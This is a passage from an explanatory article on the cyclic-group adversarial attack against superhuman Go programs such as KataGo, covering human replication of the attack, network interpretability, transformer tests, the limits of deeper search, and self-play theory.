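The adversary also began to lose more often to the earliest and weakest checkpoint in its curriculum, which it had easily beaten before. This checkpoint plays more defensive moves when it is far ahead, and it captures stones in atari even when other moves would gain more points. With so many white stones in atari around the large group, some of those captures happened to save it. Pelrine doesn't think the checkpoint judged the positions any better. Human beginners also defend too often, because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. A stronger checkpoint skips defensive moves that it evaluates as unnecessary, and it loses the game if that evaluation is wrong.

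Even after the adversary had switched to rings, it took a long time to learn to beat KataGo at high search. Pelrine suspects that leftover kos and stones in atari were one cause, because they often made the capture come too soon after KataGo's mistake for a deep search to miss it. The attacks that worked against 4,096 visits seemed to have a moves-to-capture of at least three. Towards the end of training, the adversary began making rings that led to later captures, and its win rate against deep searches rose.

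KataGo misjudged large groups with few liberties in general, not just rings, especially without search. The ring seems to have prevailed because it kept KataGo's estimate wrong even when the capture was several moves away. One expert reader inferred this from a few hundred games, and the team didn't test it, for example by training an adversary that could not use rings.

### Pelrine's own games

Pelrine then tried the attack himself. He had studied the adversary's game records, but he had no help from a computer while he played. Wang and colleagues describe his method in three steps:

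1. Place an "inside" group and let KataGo surround it, or lure it into doing so, which creates the ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before KataGo defends.

Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The trained adversary neglects the rest of the board and depends on an enormous capture. Pelrine can also play ordinary Go.

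The paper shows four of his games in diagrams, and the table gives the move number at which each diagram shows a given stage. The program resigned in every game.

| Opponent | Inner group in place | Ring surrounded | Resignation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

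In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had White and set up his inner group near the top right. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that Black's best move was the one that closed the ring. KataGo can therefore complete the ring through good local play, and its mistake comes later, when it fails to protect the ring. According to FAR AI, this game used a new network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, and it should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat.

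Against Leela Zero, Pelrine had to take a risk. After move 95 he could have connected his own stones safely, but he tried to enclose the ring instead. The enclosure held. At move 156 Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the groups around the ring, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

JBXKata005 is a customised version of KataGo that has no connection to the team. When Pelrine played it on the KGS server, it was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available there. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. In one of his wins, Pelrine's surrounding stones had already made the capture unavoidable by move 189, when the ring still had several liberties, and he completed it by move 237.

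Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 three, five and then nine handicap stones and won every time. The first step was slightly harder because the bot, with black stones already spread over the whole board, surrounded his inner group before he could develop it. His own ring around the bot's stones, completed at move 141, had many gaps. The bot could easily have made two eyes inside it or captured some of the key white stones, but it did neither.

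Fifteen games are too few to give a precise win rate. A player with a true win rate of 70% would win 14 or more out of 15 about one time in thirty. Pelrine won only six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. But the exact rate matters little for whether people can use the attack, since even top professionals normally can't beat such programs in an even game, let alone after giving them nine stones.

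The attack still takes some skill. Pelrine is an expert, and he had to keep a long encirclement together while defending territory elsewhere. We can't tell from his games whether a weak amateur could do the same. The novice's win was against the cyclic-adversary, which is much easier to beat than KataGo.

People can learn the cyclic attack because it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Most other known weaknesses of Go programs are harder to use. In some very complicated openings, a program may miss the one unusual move that avoids a disadvantage, but the opponent has to know the variation precisely and the program has to play into it. In Mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally wins, but the program usually makes a good move at some point that also breaks the symmetry. The cyclic attack works against the strongest programs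 even when they search deeply, it wins the whole game, and the attacker can build the ring in different places with different stones.

KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness to cyclic attacks before. Wu thought that Go programs struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, but such groups are very rare in normal play, and the team learned of the problem only after the adversary had started winning with them. Once the adversary had produced examples, an expert could work out the idea from the game records. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported that people could defeat a superhuman Go program by learning exploits from an adversarial AI.

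### Other programs

The adversary trained only against KataGo, so its results could reflect some quirk of that program. Wang and colleagues therefore ran it, without further training, against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. ELF OpenGo made 80,000 visits per move, as it had against the four professionals, and Leela Zero made up to 40,000. Both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, a level the team estimates is superhuman.

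The adversary beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%), far below the 97% it achieves against KataGo. But the best human players almost never beat these programs, and a player of the adversary's ordinary strength, around 17 kyu, should never win. The adversary's search was also still predicting KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting the moves of Leela Zero and ELF.

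Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a far better result than the adversary's. The two results aren't strictly comparable because Leela Zero searched much less in his games (4,096 visits), but he also beat it at 100,000 visits. It makes sense that the attack transfers better when a person plays it, because a person can learn the general plan and adapt it to the opponent, whereas the adversary's network and search are both tied to the way KataGo plays. The adversary's low win rates therefore understate how vulnerable the other programs are.

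Wang and colleagues report that Wu and many others in the computer Go community have independently confirmed the weakness, and that human players have used it to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is the most interesting of these because it is the Chinese company Tencent's own program and its network isn't public. The adversary needed to run its victim's network throughout training, but a person who already knows the attack only needs to play against the program. The team concludes that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. The list gives no players, game counts or search settings, so it doesn't show how often these programs lose this way.

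### Ke Jie's claim in 2026

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. During a livestream in August 2026, he said that a person can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he explained that people had set a very weak AI against a strong one and then found that humans could do the same. He said the human plays chaotic moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses, even if it starts with a nine-stone advantage. Ke Jie called this a bug rather than a win on strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it at the time.

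Much of this fits the cyclic attack in the work of Wang and colleagues, including a program of beginner strength that beats a champion, humans who copy it, and a win after giving nine stones. He probably didn't mean the pass-adversary's trick, which fails against even a little search. But the ifeng account doesn't mention a ring, and the only program it names is AlphaGo. An outside contributor wrote the post, and ifeng hosts it without vouching for it.

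Two more posts add details, but neither is reliable. Sina's *柯洁指导AI下棋实战* (2026) connects Ke Jie's method to FAR AI's 2022 work and describes a livestreamed game in which Black captures an enormous white group. It also credits the Japanese professional Shibano Ryunosuke with steady wins over top programs by a similar method. However, the post carries a notice that an AI wrote it, and it says Shibano received the nine stones, which would make the wins no achievement for a professional. Sina's *柯洁用“装弱智”法赢AI围棋？* (2026) names FineArt as one of the programs that lost after receiving nine stones. Neither post gives a program version or a number of visits, so nobody can check their claims.

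Ke Jie was probably describing the cyclic attack, which was several years old by then, and his statement about "the best programs" is probably true of at least some of them. It may not hold for the newest ones, because KataGo's developers began training the program on ring positions in December 2022. His claim about AlphaGo is also plausible, since the attack works on several similarly built programs, but nobody can test it because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. The most prominent human win of 2026 isn't evidence either way. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 that July with a two-stone handicap, but he said in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that he used a defensive strategy, not a trap.

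## What does the network get wrong about a cyclic group?

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues measured the error with binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions equal to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the eventual winner. The penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 50% and 4.6 for 99% confidence in the eventual loser.

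In the games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits per move, the average penalty stayed high for most of the game and came close to the level of ordinary self-play only in the last 40 to 50 moves. This is consistent with an estimate that collapses at the big capture, since play can continue for a while afterward. But the collapse isn't always a single drop. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung sharply back and forth from move 248 to move 272, during a ko fight, while the adversary's estimate moved much more slowly and was less certain.

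Some of KataGo's confidence is reasonable, because it is winning for much of the game. In the annotated game from the previous section, an estimate of 99% at move 150 would have been a fair judgement of the board, and a bad prediction only because KataGo later blundered. The error to explain is the one after move 189, when the ring could no longer escape and any estimate in KataGo's favour was wrong about the board itself. A network that could recognise a doomed ring would also give the search a reason to avoid the blunder.

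### Positions that differ by one stone

A ring in a real game comes with other features, such as dead stones inside it, weak stones around it and a lopsided score, and any of these might cause the network's errors. Wang and colleagues therefore made pairs of almost identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other, and ran KataGo's network on both without search.

In the simplest pair of boards, made by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones closes or breaks the ring. The swap changes nothing else that matters to a player, including the score, the liberties of every group, which groups live or die, and the best next moves. A second pair comes from a game that one of the researchers played against KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring and alters the score by at most a point. In both pairs, the group is dead and KataGo is losing whether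 or not the ring is complete, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the two boards very differently.

David Wu found the same thing in his own tests, which he described in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. In many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, the error went away when he edited the board to break the loop, even though the inside group was still just as firmly surrounded. He also compared three kinds of position in which one group surrounds another. KataGo consistently had trouble when the surrounding group linked back to itself, whether that group's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the stones inside. It had no trouble when the surrounding group didn't link back to itself.

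These edits rule out some simpler explanations. If the network just overrated any group that encloses enemy stones, it would also have misjudged the positions without a loop. If it were misreading the inside group, breaking the ring elsewhere should not have helped. Programs other than KataGo also have this problem. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, on test positions by hand, and all of them badly misjudged cyclic groups. In the same discussion, a member of Wang's team pointed to a video in which the Chinese programs Golaxy and FineArt make the same mistake.

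### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu's explanation starts with how a convolutional network moves information. Each layer passes it only between neighbouring points, so information about a stone ten points away takes about ten layers to arrive. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. KataGo's board-wide layers provide a shortcut by sharing averages and maxima, but these don't obviously help in working out which liberties belong to which group.

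He suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial totals along its stones. If a stone has one liberty of its own and three more lie to its east, it passes a total of four to the west. Another set of totals travels east in the same way. This gives the right answer when the group is shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, a total can travel all the way around and count the same liberties again, because the totals don't record where the count began.

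A toy example shows the effect. (It is an illustration with invented numbers, and a real network's arithmetic is not this tidy.) Twelve stones form a group, and each stone has exactly one liberty of its own, so the group has 12. In every round, each stone passes to the next one its own liberty plus whatever arrived from the other side in the round before. If $r_i(t)$ is the total that stone $i$ passes to the right in round $t$, then

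$$r_i(t) = 1 + r_{i-1}(t-1), \qquad r_i(0) = 0$$

and the totals passing left follow the same rule. A stone's estimate of the group's liberties is its own one plus the two totals arriving from its neighbours.

On an open line, the leftmost stone receives nothing from the left, so it always passes 1 to the right. The stone after it passes 2, and so on. The fifth stone ends up with 4 from the left, 7 from the right and 1 of its own, which makes 12. Every other stone also settles at 12. A ring has no end stone to stop the growth, so after $t$ rounds each stone receives $t$ from each side, and its estimate is $1 + 2t$.

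| Rounds | Fifth stone of the line | Any stone in the ring | True count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 6 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 12 |

The ring's estimate first exceeds the true number of liberties in round 6, when the liberty of the stone directly opposite arrives from both sides and is counted twice. KataGo's network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for many more rounds.

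Suppose the attacker has filled every second liberty, leaving the ring with six while the stones inside it have eight. The ring has lost the capturing race. But after 20 rounds each stone's total still reaches 20, and a network that compared 20 with 8 would evaluate the ring as safe. Removing one stone turns the ring into a line, and the count becomes correct again. This would explain why changing one stone affects KataGo's evaluation so much. KataGo's hand-coded liberty markers stop at three, so for a ring with six it relies on whatever counting method the network has learned.

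Wu contrasts two ways to define a group's liberties. A person would count each empty point touching the group once. A network could more easily add up the liberties next to a stone, do the same for each neighbouring stone in turn without going straight back the way it came, and then correct for empty points that the group touches from several sides. To make this method work on rings, the network would also need to keep track of the stones it had already counted, which takes extra memory. Programmers often make the same mistake when their code explores a set of linked points without marking the ones already visited, which works on trees but fails on loops.

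The training data contains few games that would teach the network the better method. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common in Go, but a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so a count that fails only on those would rarely be wrong.

The LessWrong post's author doubted that this could be the whole story, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that KataGo solves them unless there is a large loop, which suggests that the loop itself causes the failure. He was more than 70% confident that the account is broadly right, though he said he held it "without explicit evidence or confirmation."

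Counting twice around a loop can't explain every error, because the adversary's earlier trap mostly caught large groups that weren't rings. Pelrine also found that KataGo can misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which should count as a line under the simplest version of Wu's account. The annotated game has such a position at its turning point. Pelrine suspects that an almost complete ring still looks like a ring to the network, which could happen if it treats stones that can easily connect as already connected.

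A direct test would find where the network stores something like a liberty count and check whether the count is too high for cyclic groups. That may be difficult. In the discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, one commenter expected overcounted liberties to have an effect only in some contexts. Another researcher, who had worked on Leela Zero's policy network, replied to the LessWrong post that she had not looked into the cyclic attack, and that one group had studied a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far.

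### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues examined the inside of KataGo's network, but they looked for differences rather than for a liberty count. Each main layer produces 256 grids, called channels, with one number for each point of the 19×19 board. These numbers are the layer's activations. The team recorded them for the version of the network that the cyclic-adversary had learned to beat, four older versions, and four newer ones. The two newest had also trained on positions with rings.

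The team first compared each version with the one they had attacked, using the ring position from the real game. All nine were similar up to about layer 11. The newest version gradually diverged from the others from about layer 16, and the gap was large from layer 21 or 22. When the team averaged each channel over the board, both versions that had trained on rings diverged at around layer 21. An equal amount of ordinary training had changed the network much less. The team concluded that KataGo's misjudgement probably arises in the later layers.

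At layer 26, the attacked version and the newest one differed over the whole board in two or three channels, most clearly in the two that the team labelled M4 and K15. The team then compared the two boards of each pair in the attacked version alone, and M4 and K15 stood out again.

| Pair of positions | Difference between the two boards | State of the group | Response of M4 and K15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
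| Built by hand | ring complete or broken | dead | strong |
| From a game between an author and KataGo | ring complete or broken | dead | strong |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | ring complete or still open | alive, KataGo winning | visible but fainter |
| Adapted from the same game | ring already broken on both boards | alive, KataGo winning | nothing unusual |

The last pair is a control. The team again moved a stone, but the move neither closed nor opened a ring. The two channels showed no special response, so they don't react to just any small change on the board. The team suspects that the response in the third pair was weaker because the group was alive regardless of the ring.

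The channels that respond to a ring are thus the same ones that changed when KataGo trained on rings, but this doesn't show that the error happens there. The versions begin to differ at about layer 21, five layers before M4 and K15, so these channels may just be passing on an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues think the two channels may not be the root cause but seem to be the most strongly affected.

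M4 and K15 could instead be channels that carry information about who is winning. The network evaluates the two boards in each of the first two pairs very differently, so any such channel should also differ between them. M4 and K15 respond over the whole board, as a general estimate of the result might, and the sign of their activations depends on whose turn it is. The third pair counts a little against this explanation, because the channels responded even though the group was safe and KataGo was ahead, but the response was also weaker there. Four pairs of positions are too few to decide whether the channels detect rings or are a by-product of the evaluation.

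The comparison between versions used only one ring position, so it can't fully separate what the network learned about rings from other changes the new training made in the later layers.

The missing step is to run the network on a board with a complete ring, replace the activations of M4 and K15 with those from the board with the broken ring, and see whether the evaluation becomes correct. If it does, these channels at least carry the error to the output, and if it doesn't, the error must get there by another route. Wang and colleagues named these channels as a possible place for this kind of intervention, to make KataGo more robust.

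*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) has since taken this step in chess, using the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program. The researchers broke the network's computation into features that a person can interpret, traced how these features affect one another in a given position, and confirmed the traces by changing particular features. The same method could in principle show what a Go network computes when it evaluates a ring.

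### A network without convolutions

If convolutions cause the error, a network without them might avoid it. When Wu set out his explanation, he said he had no idea whether a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, would do better, and that he knew nobody who had tried one in Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, largely the same team that built the cyclic-adversary, tested a transformer in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

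The team used a vision transformer, which cuts its input into small patches, here two points by two. In every layer, each patch can receive information directly from any other patch, however far apart they are on the board, so partial totals don't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. The program kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. The team trained it only on games against itself, so it couldn't pick up the habits of a convolutional program by imitation. They began with 4 layers, moved to 8 and finished with 16, using 563 V100 GPU-days in total.

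The result was weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search, but the team estimated that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits per move and surpassed them at 65,536. A slightly weaker setup, which used 65,536 visits and searched many branches in parallel, ranked as high as ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic-adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its results against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The team then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, and the new version won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits.

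The team's web page *Vision transformer* describes one of these wins. The adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had its inside group in place by move 49. The transformer closed the ring around it at move 248 and captured the inside group at move 255, which would normally have ended the danger. But the adversary moved back into the empty space and built a new inside group. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer agreed that this is still a cyclic-group attack.

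Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so the program needed to react early to save itself. It did not, and it resigned at move 244. He found this the easiest of the attacks he copied for the study.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary that had specialised in the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited was not unique to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable to cyclic attacks early in training, and the weakness did not appear to fade as they improved. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so a transformer may be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal skill.

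The experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without convolutions. The web page's conclusion that this rules them out as the root cause is a little too strong. Convolutions could still contribute to the error in KataGo, while the transformer makes a similar error for a different reason. A transformer also has to work out which stones belong to the same group, and it might learn to follow them step by step and lose track on a loop. The result does undermine the idea that the error follows simply from how slowly information spreads in a convolutional network. Wu's other point, that large rings are very rare in the training games, applies to both designs. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause.

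The transformer's errors probably don't arise only because 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring, since it also fails on small boards, where rings are shorter. The new adversary still beat it on 13×13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built an 11×11 position that it misjudged even with 512 visits. Black is winning in that position, but the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure dropped to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the ring position correctly, giving White 6.5%. The team concludes that a few more layers would probably not help, but leaves open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would.

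*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that interleaves convolutional and transformer blocks, which significantly reduced the cyclic-adversary's average success rate from a baseline of 70.44%. A later version of the paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), also compares the networks' evaluations of 24 openings with rings against the correct ones. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable, and note that it was trained on games played by people and convolutional programs, not on its own games.

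A lower success rate for an existing adversary is limited evidence that a network's weakness has been fixed. The pure transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits, and it looked fairly safe until the team trained an opponent specifically against it. A fair test of the hybrid would also train a new adversary against it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results on rings. KataGo's training games now also include ring positions, so good results on rings would not show whether the new design or the added positions had helped.

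## Why does deeper search not solve the problem?

KataGo loses most of its games against the cyclic-adversary even when it searches ten million visits per move. A few dozen visits were enough to stop the pass-adversary, whose trick lay only two passes ahead. A deep enough search should expose a doomed ring in the same way, by following the game until the stones are captured.

### Two moves that both look winning

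Suppose KataGo has one last chance to save its ring. Move S saves it, while move O gains a few points elsewhere and leaves the ring to die. The network thinks the ring is safe, so it gives both moves a value of 0.98. Since S then looks pointless, the policy gives it a probability of 0.02, against 0.60 for O. (The probabilities and values here are invented, but the constants are KataGo's.) After 4,096 visits, O has had about 2,458 of them and S about 82, and their PUCT scores (average value plus bonus) are

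$$\text{O: } 0.98 + 1.1 \times 0.60 \times \frac{64}{2459} \approx 0.997 \qquad \text{S: } 0.98 + 1.1 \times 0.02 \times \frac{64}{83} \approx 0.997$$

The scores balance, so the search keeps dividing its visits in the same ratio. Wu notes that, in general, the formula makes visits roughly proportional to the policy's probabilities when all values are equal. With ten million visits, O would get six million and S 200,000, and KataGo would still play O. A strong human this far ahead would play S to be safe, but KataGo's search compares the two moves' averages, which are equal and don't account for doubt about the ring.

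### How long the search takes to find the capture

More visits can change the decision only if the search reveals that O loses. That requires searching a line in which the attacker fills the ring's last liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere, and the policy also assigns those attacking moves low probability.

An untried move has no average value yet, so KataGo gives it a provisional one. Wu's rule sets this to the value of the current position minus $0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{explored}}}$, where $P_{\text{explored}}$ is the total probability of the moves already tried there. If that total is 0.9, an untried move starts 0.19 behind. If the policy gives the right attacking move a probability of 1%, its bonus after $N$ visits to the position is $1.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{N}$, while the moves already tried have a bonus of about $1.1/\sqrt{N}$. At 480 visits the attacking move's bonus reaches 0.24,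 just enough to cover the 0.19 deficit and the other moves' 0.05 bonus, and the search tries it for the first time.

From then on, the attacking move gets about 1% of the visits. If the capture requires another unlikely move, the position before that move also needs 480 visits, so the position after O needs about 48,000. Every further attacking move multiplies the number of visits needed by 100.

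| Attacking moves needed, including the capture | Moves by both sides after KataGo's mistake | Visits to O before the search first reaches the capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 480 |
| 2 | 3 | 48,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 7 | 480 million |

These figures assume that the search examines only one KataGo reply between attacking moves. Examining several takes even more computation. In a real game, the policy probably gives the attacking moves more weight as the liberties run out, and the network's evaluation often reflects the loss one move early, so the computation needed may grow more slowly than these figures imply. It still grows exponentially with the length of the trap.

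Reaching the capture once isn't enough either, because a single loss barely changes an average over thousands of visits. When O's average does fall, the search mostly moves to the next ordinary move, which still has a value of 0.98, and has to find the same capture again in that branch. This repeats for every ordinary move that the policy ranks above S. S then has to get more visits than O.

The adversary doesn't need to see nearly as far ahead, because its network has learned from about a million games which positions tend to end in a capture. Wang and colleagues varied the adversary's search against KataGo at 4,096 visits and found that the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. Searching more didn't help and may have hurt.

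### Win rates at a million visits and beyond

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, at 600 visits per move, against the ordinary KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games at each depth, the 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate is about 69% to 91% at one million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million. KataGo clearly does better at these depths than at 4,096 visits, but 50 games are too few to tell whether ten million visits are better than one million. Deeper search also doesn't reduce KataGo's losing margins. In the eight games at ten million visits that FAR AI lists, the adversary wins six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses two by 127.5 and 282.5.

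To judge whether an improvement like this is large, Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing it with the program's improvement against a fixed copy of itself. They call a program inference-compute-robust if its results against an attacker improve quickly by this standard as it searches more. Published numbers allow a rough version of this comparison for the original adversary. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits gains an earlier KataGo network about 834 Elo points in ordinary play, or about 490 points for each tenfold increase. The drop in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% corresponds to a gain for KataGo of about 460 points over a 2,400-fold increase in search, or about 135 points for each tenfold increase. The two figures cover different networks and ranges of search, and the 50-game result is uncertain, but the gap is too wide for these differences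 to explain fully. Search seems to help KataGo much less against this adversary than against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about later, defended programs facing their strongest adversaries.

Ten million visits also take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The shortest of the eight games that FAR AI lists has 306 moves, about half of them KataGo's, so KataGo would need more than six days to play it on such a machine. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many visits per move when it beat four professionals.

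### Why the win rate alone is hard to interpret

When KataGo searches more, the adversary may win less often without KataGo judging rings any better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the policy alone, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. This was clear with an older version of the adversary, trained against at most 256 visits. Its win rate fell steeply as KataGo's search grew, but it won all its games when it simulated KataGo's full search at each step.

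In five of KataGo's nine wins at a million visits, the adversary threw away a winning position where a fuller simulation found the right move. KataGo had therefore got into a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games. A partial simulation would take the attacker fairly little computation, since simulating 100 KataGo visits at each step adds about 60,000 visits to the adversary's move, compared with the million that KataGo makes.

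KataGo at ten million visits also searches 76 times as much as the strongest version the adversary trained against. An adversary trained against such deep searches might win more often, but training it would take an enormous amount of compute.

Another possibility is that deeper search leads KataGo to build fewer rings for reasons unrelated to their safety. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one. If this were the main effect, KataGo would win more games but be no better at recognizing the danger when a ring did appear.

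### Searching fixed positions

The team therefore tested KataGo without the adversary. Pelrine went through games in which the older adversary had beaten KataGo at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won with best play. He chose ten positions in which the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, because in many positions a player can postpone the decision with a threat that the opponent must answer. The team then ran KataGo's search on each of the ten with more and more visits and checked which move it ranked first.

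They later did the same for six short traps from a random sample of the adversary's wins. In these traps, the capture came only three moves after KataGo's mistake.

| Visits | Ten positions: right move | Ten positions: inconclusive move | Ten positions: losing move | Six short traps: right move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
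| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

This is the best evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, because the position is the same each time and the adversary's skill plays no part. But one expert chose the positions by hand, all from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, so more search could hardly have made the results worse. The improvement also isn't perfectly steady. In one position, KataGo found the right move at 50,000 visits, preferred an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to the right one at 250,000.

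KataGo solved none of the short traps with 5,000 visits, even though the attacker needed only two moves to finish each one. In one of them, it still chose the wrong move at a million visits and found the right one only at 2.5 million. By the arithmetic above, finding a two-move attack takes 48,000 visits if the policy gives each attacking move a 1% probability, and about 1.3 million if it gives each 0.3%. The paper doesn't report the actual probabilities, and some of the visits may have gone into ruling out other ordinary moves.

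Wang and colleagues consider 500,000 visits feasible, which is fair for analysing a single position, but at the speed quoted above, that many visits would take more than three minutes per move. The ten positions also came from an adversary that had never trained against a deep search, so they show what search can do against fairly simple traps.

### Longer traps

The finished adversary, which had trained against up to 131,072 visits, sets harder traps. The team compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 wins from the earlier, low-search games. For each game they measured moves-to-capture, which is the number of moves in the fastest possible capture plus any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. The average was 6.36 moves in the low-search games and 8.36 in the high-search games. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time ($p = 0.0143$).

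Two extra moves include one more attacking move, which in the invented example means that finding the capture takes 100 times as much search. The team's explanation is that the adversary learned to prefer longer traps during its extra training. Selection may also account for much of the difference, though probably not all of it, because if KataGo's deep search escapes the short traps, only the long ones appear among the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect can't be substantial because the adversary won 76.7% of the high-search games in this analysis (72% in the main results), but their data allow it to be fairly large. Six of the 25 low-search games had three-move traps, and none of the high-search games had a trap shorter than five. Removing those six games raises the low-search average from 6.36 to 7.42, which closes about half the gap with the high-search average.

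The most extreme test used five positions from random games in which the adversary had beaten KataGo at a million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win, but this time KataGo had a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. On the hardware mentioned above, a billion visits would take more than four days for a single move, and the team estimates that this is around a hundred times the search that programs typically use in tournaments against each other. The sample is small and came only from games that KataGo had lost, so a billion visits may well let it avoid many other traps. But the result makes it unlikely that faster computers alone will solve the problem.

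More search protects KataGo from many of the traps set by an opponent that trained only against shallow searches, but an opponent that trained against deeper searches can still beat it at any practical depth. The data therefore fit both of Wang and colleagues' statements, that search "is not a practical defense" and that it is a practical tool for making programs more robust.

Search depth also matters during training. KataGo's developers trained the attacked network's policy on examples from searches of at most 1,500 visits, about the same as the 1,600 at which KataGo misplayed all sixteen positions in the table. If similar positions had come up in self-play, the policy would probably have learned to copy the losing move. Only the result of the game could have trained the value output to recognize that the ring was in danger.

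## Why does self-play leave gaps in simple concepts?

Self-play should remove a weakness like this. If one copy of KataGo fails to defend a ring, the other copy can win by capturing it. Training then reinforces the capture and, in time, the defence. Wang and colleagues expected most weaknesses to disappear this way, and wrote that easily discovered exploits "will tend to have already been found by self-play training." Something like this has been proved for an idealised form of self-play.

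### What the proof requires

Nothing is hidden from either player in Go, so a perfect strategy exists that no opponent can exploit. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, that strategy doesn't need to be random. But a program that keeps learning to beat itself won't necessarily find it.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a toy called the disc game that shows how this can go wrong. A player is a point $v = (v_1, v_2)$ in a disc, here of radius 1. When $v$ plays $w$, the result for $v$ is

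$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

and a positive number is a win. Suppose each new player is the best possible reply to the one before.

| Player | Position | Result against the previous player | Result against the first player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | – |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

Each player beats the one before it by the largest possible margin, yet the fourth loses to the first, and the fifth is identical to the first. A developer who compared each version only with the one before it would see steady progress. The player at the centre, (0, 0), draws with everyone and so can't be exploited, but this kind of training never gets close to it.

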